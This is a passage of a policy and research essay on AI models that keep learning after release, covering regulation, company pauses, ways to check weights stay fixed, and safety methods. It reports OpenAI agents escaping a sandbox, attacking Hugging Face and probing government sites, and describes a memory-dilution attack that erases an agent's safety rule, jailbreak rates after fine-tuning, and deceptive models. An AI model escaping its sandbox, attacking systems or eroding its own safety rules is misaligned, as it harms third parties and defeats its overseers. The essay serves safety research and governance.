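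Under OpenAI's policy, a change in how a model is deployed, such as allowing fine-tuning, may call for a new assessment. Learning from use is a bigger change, so OpenAI would probably have to assess a model before turning learning on. The policy, as quoted by METR, also requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans" for the most dangerous abilities, which OpenAI labels Critical. That requirement would cover a model that reached this level by learning inside the company, if OpenAI detected that it had. The wording may change, since Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company was revising its rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

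### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must assess them again after a "substantial modification". This is a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A system can keep learning after sale without a new assessment if the provider "pre-determined" the changes and documented them in the first one.

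The Act therefore allows bounded updates to high-risk systems without a fresh assessment each time. How well this protects people depends on how precisely providers must describe the changes in advance. A description like "the system will improve with feedback" would cover nearly anything, while a list of permitted changes, with tests that each version must pass, would rule out most of what people mean by learning a job. Regulators haven't yet had to decide how precise the descriptions must be, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

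General-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, have separate rules. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model, so their duties continue after release. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, explains these duties in more detail. Developers who sign it agree to update their report on a model when they have reason to think the case for accepting its risks has been "materially undermined". They also agree to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but can skip that update if the model hasn't changed. This exemption gives them a small incentive to keep weights fixed.

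The rules are weakest when a customer's use changes the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If a bank's agent has a trillion weights and learns from 25 million tokens in six months, it uses

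6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> = 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations

If the original model took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the one-third threshold is about 220,000 times as much. The bank's agent could learn for a hundred thousand years without exceeding it. The original developer would still have duties if it ran the agent for the bank, but an open-weight model on the bank's own computers could change a great deal without anyone having to reassess it under these rules.

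### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report before or when they deploy "a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Nightly updates could avoid this requirement if no single night's change was substantial. The law leaves the largest developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification counts as substantial. A developer could choose to measure the total change since its last report, or to measure each update separately and miss slow drift that the total would reveal.

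California could settle the point in guidance or a later amendment. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how the state carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended this year to follow California's law closely, so it has much the same weakness. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups both with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic has supported. Transparency rules alone wouldn't stop a developer from letting a model learn, and would at most make the developer explain what it had done.

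SB 53 also requires the largest developers to report to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, summarizing any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The rule covers internal use, where learning is likely to start, but the state sees only a summary of what the company itself has assessed.

Computing thresholds are another weak point. California and the EU use the amount of computing that went into a model as a sign of how dangerous it might be. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that this measure becomes less reliable if models gain abilities from their users. There could then be at least as many models as users, which he thinks might make regulation based on individual models unworkable.

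One alternative is to regulate developers' general practices instead of each model. Wilf-Townsend warns that this has a similar limit, because careful conduct before release counts for less if the important changes come afterwards. Goemans, Altman and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reach a more moderate conclusion in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026). They would keep rules on models but add monitoring after release and rules for the companies that build products on models and the cloud services that run them. They suggest monitoring especially for models that keep learning after release, but note that much depends on how the learning works.

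Courts would also have trouble assigning fault. In an example from Wilf-Townsend, a developer takes care that its model doesn't discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then teaches it to discriminate illegally. The agent didn't mean to cause the change and couldn't have tested for it, while the developer, who could have, no longer controlled the model. If courts couldn't agree on who was at fault, developers would pay for less of the harm to others, and liability would do less to make models that keep learning unprofitable.

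### What medical devices show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with this problem for longer than any AI regulator. In a 2019 discussion paper, it called an algorithm locked if it "provides the same result each time the same input is applied to it" and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes through a defined learning process. A chatbot with fixed weights isn't locked in this sense, because it can give different answers to the same question.

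Makers of medical software traditionally had to ask the FDA again before making a significant change. In 2022, Congress gave them another route, called a predetermined change control plan. Imagine a company that sells software to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, and wants to improve it as clinics buy new cameras. The numbers here are invented, but the steps follow the FDA's guidance:

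1. Before sale, the company lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from two new cameras.
2. It writes a protocol that sets out where the new images will come from, how it will retrain the software, and what each new version must achieve. For example, a version might have to find at least 87 percent of diseased eyes and correctly clear at least 90 percent of healthy ones.
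3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the planned changes, including how they might affect one another.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
5. The company later retrains the software and tests it. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. If it fails, or if the company wants to detect a different disease, the plan doesn't cover the change.

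This is closer to Cursor's update cycle than to a model that learns while it works. People decide in advance what may change, and each version has to pass a test before it reaches patients. The guidance allows software to carry out planned updates automatically, but the plan must still describe how the company will check them. In 2019, the FDA wrote that the AI devices it had authorised typically used locked algorithms. It has since authorised devices with change plans, but there is no well-known case of a device being allowed to keep retraining itself on patients without a test of each new version.

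The precedent shows that a regulator can allow software to change and still assess it, and that an industry can work with mostly frozen software for years. But it depends on conditions that general AI models don't meet. Retinal software answers one question, and specialists can establish the right answer for each photograph. Nobody could list in advance everything a general agent might learn while working at a bank, or set a passing standard for all of it.

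Every maker of a medical device needs permission to sell it, so a company that keeps its software locked won't lose customers to a rival whose software learns without approval. Developers of general models in the United States don't need a licence to release them, so they don't have this protection. The FDA's method could still work for narrow uses of AI, such as an agent that only processes invoices. For a general model, it would work better as a limit on learning, with a fixed set of dangerous abilities that no version may acquire.

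### What companies have done under pressure

Without binding rules, freezing depends on companies' willingness to hold back. Anthropic's record shows the risk of relying on that. Version 2.2 of its policy described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026.

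Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow those recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic (2026) also says on its policy page that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

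Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that, on balance, a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it won't follow. Both views can be right. One company's promise to keep weights fixed may likewise last only until keeping it hurts the company.

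OpenAI's conduct this year is better evidence that companies can hold back. In August, it announced a two-week pause in part of its training after the Hugging Face attack. In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company had stopped training its newest models. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. These decisions delayed OpenAI in a close race, and no law required them.

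But OpenAI acted after obvious failures. Its agents had attacked another company and probed government websites, and the shelved model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. If a model's weights are updated during deployment, its behaviour might worsen too gradually to produce such an obvious failure.

Anthropic says its latest delay didn't follow an accident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, replies that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic had released two models on 9 November. According to the same post, Anthropic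 gave up more when it held back its Mythos model from February to June and, by Amodei's account, probably lost much of a several-month lead.

Freezing restricts a company less than these pauses did. A developer with frozen models can keep training and sell a better version every few months, so it gives up only the extra revenue that learning after release would bring. But it gives that up for as long as the rule lasts, while its rivals' learning models may be improving. A company's restraint for six weeks is therefore weak evidence that it would hold back for five years.

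### Proposals to slow development

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, accepted that voluntary action isn't enough. It rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed five principles for a law. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators based inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of frontier development.

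Under the proposal described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would assess risks each time they began to train a new frontier model, began to use one internally, or released one. That would close a large gap in rules that apply only to products. But the requirement still depends on a model being "new", and a model that changes slightly every night may never count as new.

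This difficulty is greater for the speed limit. Amodei proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Suppose its internal model learned every night. If no single night made the model much more capable, the wait would never begin, and the model could keep helping to build its successor while it improved. If every night's version counted as new, researchers could use only snapshots frozen at least 14 days earlier. The wording of such a law would therefore determine, perhaps unintentionally, whether it permits continual learning in AI research.

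Amodei's fifth principle avoids this problem because it applies to what a model can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and a company couldn't train or deploy a model above them without matching improvements in safety. If the agency required regular tests, the principle would cover a model that gradually crossed a threshold after release as well as a new model. Anthropic's earlier proposal for a federal law, which The Decoder describes, would require a risk report at least every six months and let an agency block or withdraw models. Together, those two rules would handle gradual learning better than a rule that applies only when a company releases a model.

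Critics doubt these plans and Anthropic's commitment to them. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI says the waiting periods are too short to stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models. Tech Trenches says the draft bill let officials ask a court to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Slow drift would almost never meet that standard. An Anthropic official later said the company would revise its provision on state laws.

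Common Dreams also reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to approving models one at a time. They argue that this can't work, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do in future, and that it would give companies official approval for dangerous work. If they are right about fixed models, approving a model that will keep changing is even harder.

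Companies could also agree among themselves to keep models frozen, but competition law may hinder this. If the largest developers promised one another not to sell models that learn after release, they would be agreeing to withhold a feature that customers want. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, by Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), was written for companies considering pacts of this general kind. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, Amodei thinks governments may have to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

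### Checking that weights haven't changed

A rule or agreement to keep weights fixed is more useful if outsiders can tell when someone breaks it. Part of this is easy, because software can turn a file of any size into a short code called a cryptographic hash. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same hash. A tester could record the hash when assessing a model and ask for it again a year later. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the developer can keep them secret.

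A matching hash proves that the company still has the tested file, but not that the file is in use. The company could store that file and serve customers from another. It could also leave the main weights unchanged and train a small add-on, which would change the model's behaviour without changing the main file's hash. Inspectors would therefore have to check every file that affects the model's output and confirm that the chips serving customers had loaded those files. Some recent AI chips can produce a signed record of the software they are running. This could help, but the record would also have to cover the weights, and inspectors would need one from every data centre.

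Outsiders can also compare answers to check whether a model has changed. Suppose the tested model agrees to a borderline request 30 percent of the time, and the model now in use agrees 33 percent of the time. A tester who asked about 1,900 times would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing had changed. The test would cost very little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a more general version of this idea in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They compared 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 gave a detectably different distribution of answers.

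Comparing a model's answers with the original's can't prove whether the weights have changed. The answers may differ because the company edited its standing instructions, added a filter or compressed the model to save money. Matching answers don't prove that the weights are the same either, since Bakman and colleagues showed that two networks can answer alike and still react differently to later training. With a closed model, only the developer or a tester with access to the saved checkpoint can say what the original answers should look like. Comparing answers is an easy way to decide where to inspect, but it can't replace an inspection.

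The evaluators that some companies have begun to admit are the best hope for inspection. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, though Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic cut from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says evaluators still don't have the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Checking for a freeze would require less access than most of their work. Evaluators would need hashes, records of which files the chips had loaded, and a saved copy of the model to test, but not the company's research plans.

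A freeze is also easier to check than a slowdown. To enforce the 14-day wait, someone has to judge whether an experiment is safety work, which is allowed, or capabilities work, which isn't. With a freeze, they have to check whether a file has changed, which has a definite answer. This is an advantage of a rule about weights, even though capability thresholds are closer to what people worry about.

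The advantage mostly disappears for models that a company uses only internally. Outsiders can't send questions to a model they don't know exists, and developers train and alter models every day for legitimate reasons, so a changed file inside the company wouldn't prove a violation. Agreements between countries face this problem on a larger scale. Amodei thinks that any deal with an authoritarian government must account for possible secret violations, according to NDTV Profit. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. Governments could start with models sold to the public, where a broken promise to keep weights fixed would be easiest to detect, but the learning systems most useful for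 building more powerful AI would probably not be among them.

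## Safety work to prepare before released models learn

Rules and promises may not keep weights fixed, so developers need ways to check a model that keeps learning after release. Most proposed methods are untested on a general model that updates its weights in use. Some need years of data, so researchers would have to start while models are still frozen.

### Letting a system learn in a sandbox

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a sandbox for tracking how a system changes as it learns. In this closed simulated environment, many copies of the system work and learn over many sessions. At regular intervals, testers switch learning off, test each copy's abilities and behaviour, and switch learning back on.

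Testers can write the tasks in advance, which lets them try deliberate attacks. They can have other models play customers who react to what the agent does. Or they can let the agent choose its own next task, though its choices may differ if the setup looks like a test.

Testers could run 200 copies of an invoice agent for 60 days, each in a different simulated company, and examine every copy at the start and after every five days. Each pair of consecutive tests would give one example of a starting state, the experience that followed and the result, so the run would produce 2,400 examples. Testers could use these to train a predictor to estimate how a working agent will change over its next five days. But if only one copy in a hundred went wrong, the predictor would have just two bad cases to learn from.

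The runs would also show how often ordinary work leads to bad behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues think this is the main defence against accidental drift. They rely more on the predictor to defend against attackers. It could flag a suspicious series of inputs before the agent has changed much.

A sandbox also needs a comparison group, since an agent may behave badly for reasons unrelated to learning. *SEABench* (2026) pairs each agent that updates itself with one that doesn't. In its opening example, the updating agent learns something useful from one task, applies it too widely and reveals access information unnecessarily in another task. The paired agent doesn't reveal it. The benchmark covers agents that update themselves without changing their weights, so researchers can already run this kind of test.

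The best evidence on forecasting misbehavior comes from frozen models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its use of tools. The researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the real figures, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. If a forecast of 1 in 10,000 is off by a factor of five, the real rate is either 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 2,000. Errors would probably be larger for a model that keeps learning, because the forecast would also have to account for changes in the model.

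Researchers could build sandboxes for agents with stored notes within about a year, because simulated users and workplaces already exist. Predictors will take longer because a six-month forecast takes six months to check. Three rounds of checking and correction would take at least a year and a half.

### Why a clean sandbox record can mislead

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles, both familiar from the study of systems that change over time. The first is sensitivity to small differences. If an agent reads two emails in a different order, it may write a different note, which changes its next decision and then the replies it gets.

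Suppose two copies of an agent differ by 0.001 on a scale where 1 is a serious difference in behaviour. If the gap doubles every week, it reaches 1 after about ten weeks. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast of the agent's behaviour by only another ten weeks. Weather forecasters face the same limit, even though they understand the physics well. Nobody knows whether learning agents are this sensitive to small initial differences.

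The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, which mathematicians call attractors. A marble dropped into a landscape with two hollows settles in one of them, and you can't learn about the other by watching its path. An agent might likewise settle into being careful, or into being permissive if people keep bringing it requests that other agents refuse. Sandbox runs that all end in careful behaviour don't rule out the permissive outcome.

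Testers need only two nearly identical copies that end up far apart to prove that a model is sensitive to small differences, and only one run that settles into bad behaviour to prove that a bad end state exists. But they can't rule out either problem, however many clean runs they see.

Clean runs still provide some evidence. If 1 percent of histories ended badly, 300 independent runs would all be clean only about 5 percent of the time:

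0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05

After 300 runs without a bad outcome, testers can be fairly confident that the rate of bad outcomes is below 1 percent. Among a million customers, that could still mean nearly 10,000 bad outcomes. The estimate also assumes that real histories resemble the simulated ones and last no longer, and an attacker would look for histories that violate these assumptions. The customer service agent that Shao and colleagues tested behaved steadily for 50 rounds before it changed, so a 50-round sandbox test would have missed the change.

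Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that every general learning system may face these obstacles, but argue that only experiments can settle the question. They recommend testing today's systems first and using the results to design learning methods that are easier to predict.

### Memory that people can read and edit

Storing lessons as text lets people and monitors check and correct them, but people also need to know which notes the agent retrieved for a task and how it used them. The notes provide only part of the safety benefit if nobody can follow how the agent searches them, or if it uses them without mentioning them in its reasoning. It also helps if people can detach the notes from the model and compare its behaviour with and without them.

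Attackers can exploit the way agents condense their notes. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack that dilutes a safety rule. Suppose an agent's notes include the rule "phone the supplier before changing its bank details". An attacker sends messages that lead the agent to write dozens of similar but weaker notes, such as "phone the supplier if the change looks unusual". When the agent next condenses its notes, it merges these with the original rule and loses that rule, leaving no record of it in later versions. Developers could prevent this particular loss by keeping essential rules in a file that the agent can't rewrite.

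Even without an attacker, an agent's notes may not reflect what influences its decisions. Researchers have only begun to study how faithful such notes are. There would also be too many notes for people to read. A million agents that each write 1,000 tokens a day produce a billion tokens daily, so other models would have to do most of the reading.

Dividing the memory into separate parts might limit the damage from a bad note. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, measures how much an agent's behaviour changes when it updates its memory, and argues that an update affects fewer tasks if the agent stores its lessons in separate modules. A bad lesson about invoices would then have little effect on hiring, as long as the agent looked in the right module for each task.

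Storing what an agent learns as readable notes is the most mature of the proposals, because products already do it. Tools that check those notes could improve within a year or two. The main uncertainty is whether text can hold enough of what an agent learns. If it can't, developers could still keep lessons about permissions and refusals in text and use weight updates for skills.

### Reversible updates

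A developer can save each version of the model's weights along with a record of the experience that produced it. This makes it easy to restore an earlier version, but removing one bad lesson is harder. If an agent learned something harmful on night 40 and the developer notices on night 200, deleting the night 40 update isn't enough, because every later update built on it. The developer has to reload the version from night 39 and repeat 160 nights of training without the harmful material.

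Chen and colleagues find that even the necessary records aren't yet routine. For an agent with add-on weights, the developer would need to record where each add-on came from, when it was active and how to restore the one before it. A complete record can still fail to reveal drift, because the standard for accepting updates may have changed. For example, if an agent started to count a manager's thanks as proof that a shortcut was safe, its log would show only updates that passed its own check.

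Undoing an update can't recall emails or payments the agent has already sent, so it works best when each update is also delayed before it takes effect. The agent could learn each night while the previous version kept working, and the new version would take over only after passing tests. Developers could build this in months with the tools they use for ordinary fine-tuning. The delay would matter little to customers unless they needed the agent to learn within the day.

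### Limits on distance from the tested checkpoint

A developer could also limit how far the weights move in total. Under one simple rule, software would pull the weights 10 percent of the way back to the tested checkpoint each night, then allow a learning step of at most 1 unit. If d is the distance from the checkpoint,

d<sub>new</sub> ≤ 0.9 × d<sub>old</sub> + 1

An agent that starts at the checkpoint can then never move more than 10 units away from it. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend a related "contractive" rule, which makes copies that start apart move closer together over time. This would remove the sensitivity that makes long forecasts unreliable. But pulling the weights back also weakens what the agent has learned. Under the 10 percent rule, a lesson the agent never repeats loses half its strength in about a week.

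Distance between weights is a poor guide to behaviour, since a small change in weights can have a large effect. Developers can measure changes in the model's answers instead. If the tested version refuses a certain request with probability q and the new version refuses it with probability p, a standard measure of the difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

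where ln is the natural logarithm. If refusals fall from 90 to 80 percent, D is 0.044. If they fall from 99 to 1 percent, D is about 4.5. But developers usually limit the average over many requests. If that collapse affected only one request in 10,000 and nothing else changed, the average would be 0.00045, a hundredth of what a ten-point fall on every request would produce. A limit on the average could therefore stop a harmless change in tone and allow a rare but dangerous one. Developers would need separate limits for dangerous requests, which means knowing in advance what those are.

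Developers also have to choose which earlier version to compare an updated model with. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes continual alignment as training a model on current preferences while penalising its distance from earlier aligned versions. As with rules on reassessment, comparing the model only with last night's version would let small changes add up. Comparing it with a fixed version prevents this, but makes it harder for the model to adapt when people's preferences have changed.

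Penalties of this kind are already common in training, but nobody knows what distance is safe, and researchers would have to let many agents learn for months to find out. Even then, an agent within the limit could have the hidden fragility that Bakman and colleagues demonstrated.

### Suspending learning automatically

Pacchiardi and colleagues also propose that software should stop or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict how the agent will change. A developer could set the limit in advance. For example, if the monitor's predictions are reliable for only 30 days ahead, the agent would stop learning after 30 days until someone tested it again. Pausing learning needn't interrupt the customer's work, because the agent can keep running with fixed weights. A developer can therefore tolerate more false alarms than if each one shut the agent down.

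OpenAI's recent monitoring gives some idea of how fast such a system could react. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, detectors first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and actions, and alert a person if necessary. When a model reached the live internet during a training run in September, the system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the incident three minutes later.

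OpenAI also tested the new system on the records of the Hugging Face attack. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI already knew about that attack when it built the system. Both cases also involved an obvious event, whereas an agent that becomes slightly less careful each week may never do anything that stands out from the week before.

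Developers could soon build a switch that stops a model from learning after a serious incident. They will need good predictors of the model's behavior before they can build one that stops learning when the model becomes less predictable.

### Repeated character training

Character training teaches a model lasting dispositions, such as honesty, as well as rules about particular requests. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a learning model could receive a little character training every day before returning to use. The post bases this on the update cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe for Cursor's Composer, but that cycle includes no character training, and nobody has yet tried adding it to the updates of a model in use.

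In a related and encouraging experiment, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) took several models that had finished safety training and trained them further on 60,000 samples of chemistry material. Attempts to trick the models into harmful answers succeeded about 2 percent of the time before this training and 20 to 60 percent of the time afterwards. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 samples from the original safety training, the rate stayed at about 2 percent. Those samples added only 5 percent to the new training data, so a developer could easily include them.

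Some of these models had learned the intended values from the start of pretraining. After the chemistry training, they kept more of those values than the others did, but were no better protected against tricks. Early training therefore doesn't remove the need to repeat safety training later.

Further training may also repair a model that has already been damaged. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, 2026) reports that training on a few hundred harmless samples restored good behaviour in models that had become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. The brief safety training that Shao and colleagues tried helped much less, perhaps because their model had never had full safety training, so there was less good behaviour to restore.

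Each of these experiments tested a single repair, and a working agent might need hundreds. The results can also depend on which character is trained. In *Context Awareness*, most of the characters trained into the small model Llama 3.1 8B protected it against later harmful training. A sarcastic character made the damage much worse, although it protected a Qwen model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the main trade-offs of character training as still unknown in 2026.

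Repetition could also preserve the wrong motives. A commenter on *A list of research directions in character training* argues that training a model on its own writing tends to strengthen the motives it already has. This would help a well-behaved model, but could entrench deception in one that was only pretending to behave well. For a deceptive model, text from a different model might be safer. The argument is untested, and a developer would need to know which kind of model it has to act on it.

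Researchers could run several hundred cycles of learning and repair on an open-weight model within months. This would be one of the most useful early experiments, because it would show whether repairs keep working or gradually lose their effect.

### Detecting change inside the weights

A model's answers may not reveal every change, so researchers also compare its internal activity before and after training. Wang used sparse autoencoders, tools that break this activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Comparing activity before and after training that caused emergent misalignment, Wang found several features linked to misaligned characters. The feature for a toxic character controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it.

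A developer could check such features after every update. This works best for problems researchers have already identified. As the model learns, it may also develop new concepts that a tool built on the old checkpoint can't represent, so the tool would need updating. These models had also changed dramatically after narrow training, while months of ordinary work might produce changes that are harder to detect.

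Developers can also change a model's internal activity directly. *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones* describes a method that keeps this activity within a range typical of a helpful assistant. Harmful responses fell from 83 to 41 percent in a model with 32 billion weights and from 65 to 33 percent in one with 70 billion, while scores for mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. But about half the harmful responses remained, and the safe range might shift as a model learns.

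Research on internal features is already useful for comparing one frozen release with the next, but it will probably take several years to produce an alarm that developers can rely on without other tests.

### Guards that learn

A guard is a separate model or set of rules that checks an agent's actions and can block them. Developers can let the guard learn while the agent's weights stay fixed. In *SHE* (2026), software revises written safety rules after analyzing an agent's past runs, and keeps only the revisions that pass checks. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) revises written rules after every task and also trains the guard's weights, with a penalty for moving away from its starting version.

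They tested several arrangements on the same 1,024 simulated tasks, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent.

| Protection | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| A fixed guard | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| *SHE*, with rules revised after each task | 24.1% | 63.9% |
| *SafeCoEvo*, nothing revised | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| *SafeCoEvo*, rules revised | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| *SafeCoEvo*, rules revised and guard retrained | 14.0% | 76.1% |

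Revising the readable rules, which changed no weights, cut unsafe outcomes by about ten points, and retraining the guard cut them by four more. The guard's new weights came into use only halfway through the test, so the result may understate their effect.

The results depend on reliable feedback. After each task, the benchmark reported to the system whether the outcome was unsafe. An agent working for an accountant rarely gets such clear feedback, and an attacker could try to supply false reports. The agent in the benchmark also stayed frozen throughout. If both agent and guard learned from the same misleading experience, the guard might come to accept the agent's new habits.

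*ANCHOR* (2026) comes closer to that case. It adds an outside supervising model to a programming model that trains itself, and compares the result with unsupervised self-training. But the programming model has only 3 billion weights, so the experiment is weak evidence about a leading agent. Guards that learn could be dependable for frozen agents in a year or two, but the tests needed for agents whose weights change have hardly begun.

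### Safety cases that expire

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. A model that learned in use could change a great deal without moving to another stage, and so without triggering either review.

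Developers of frozen models know to test again at each new release. A model that learns continuously can change without a new release to prompt testing, so its safety case would need expiry conditions, such as a date, a number of updates, a distance from the tested checkpoint, or access to a new tool. Once any condition was met, learning would stop until the developer renewed the case. Unlike the predetermined change plans used for medical devices, this approach wouldn't require the developer to list every permitted change in advance.

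The earlier example of daily updates shows how a developer could set a date. If each update has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an unwanted change, and the developer will accept a total chance of 5 percent, the case lasts 51 days, because

0.999<sup>51</sup> ≈ 0.95

If the chance per update is 1 percent, the case lasts only five days. Nobody has measured the actual chance, so the first expiry dates would be guesses, and a developer in a hurry would have a reason to underestimate it. Someone outside the company should therefore be able to challenge the estimate.

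Developers could start writing expiry conditions for their safety cases now. Frozen models need them too, because new tools, longer memories and newly discovered tricks can make an old safety case wrong.

### Safer methods may speed up learning

Much of this safety work would also make models that keep learning easier to sell. Developers freeze weights partly because new training can overwrite old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and a method that protects safety training from this might protect other skills too. Sandboxes for measuring how agents change could also serve as benchmarks for building agents that learn faster. Training on people's ratings is a precedent, since it made chatbots safe enough for the public and probably sped up the whole industry.

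Whether a readable learning method reduces risk depends on whether it replaces unreadable weight learning or only precedes it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that, without any safety work, developers adopt unreadable weight learning after four years, and that it carries a 3 percent yearly risk of a serious accident. Over ten years, the yearly risks add up to 18 percent. Now suppose researchers develop a readable method that arrives after two years and carries a yearly risk of 1 percent. If it replaces the unreadable method permanently, the total is 8 percent. If it is used only until year four, the total is 20 percent, slightly higher than without the safety work.

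The case for developing readable memory early therefore depends on it being hard to replace later. Once companies rely on readable notes, they will build tools to search them, share them between agents and find the cause of mistakes. A rival method would have to be enough of an improvement to justify replacing those tools. Models' written reasoning may already be hard to replace for a similar reason, since developers use it both to monitor models and to improve products. In the game between two developers, having to replace the tools would raise c, the private loss from letting weights change.

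However, a developer could adopt weight updates and still keep the notes and all their tools. Customers would see the same files as before, but the files would no longer contain everything the agent had learned. Early adoption of notes would then make switching only slightly harder. The argument is strongest if text turns out to be good enough for most jobs, because weight updates would then add little that customers would pay for.

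Researchers can reduce the danger by choosing what to work on and what to publish. Expiry conditions, update records and tests for lost refusals do little to help a model learn, but methods that prevent forgetting help a great deal. Researchers who develop those methods should have a specific reason to think the safety benefit outweighs the danger. Keeping such a method private would slow its spread but also prevent outsiders from checking it.

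### What to do first

Nobody knows whether weights will stay frozen, so the safest choice is work that helps either way. The table lists that work first. The times are rough estimates based on how much of each item already exists.

| Work | If weights stay frozen | If weights change in use | Time until dependable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable memory, with tests and monitors for it | Needed now | Still needed, because agents would probably keep notes too | 1–2 years |
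| Update records and expiring safety cases | Useful when memory, tools or threats change | Essential | Months for records, longer for sound expiry dates |
| Detection of internal change | Compares one release with the next | May reveal what answers hide | Several years |
| Guards that learn | Already promising in simulations | Hardly tested | 1–2 years for frozen agents |
| Character training that survives more training | Protects models that customers fine-tune | Essential | About a year for first results |
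| Reversible updates, distance limits and automatic suspension | Mostly useful during training | Essential | Months for basic versions, years for well-chosen limits |
| Predictors of how weights will change behaviour | Little use | Very useful if the obstacles prove mild | 3 years or more |

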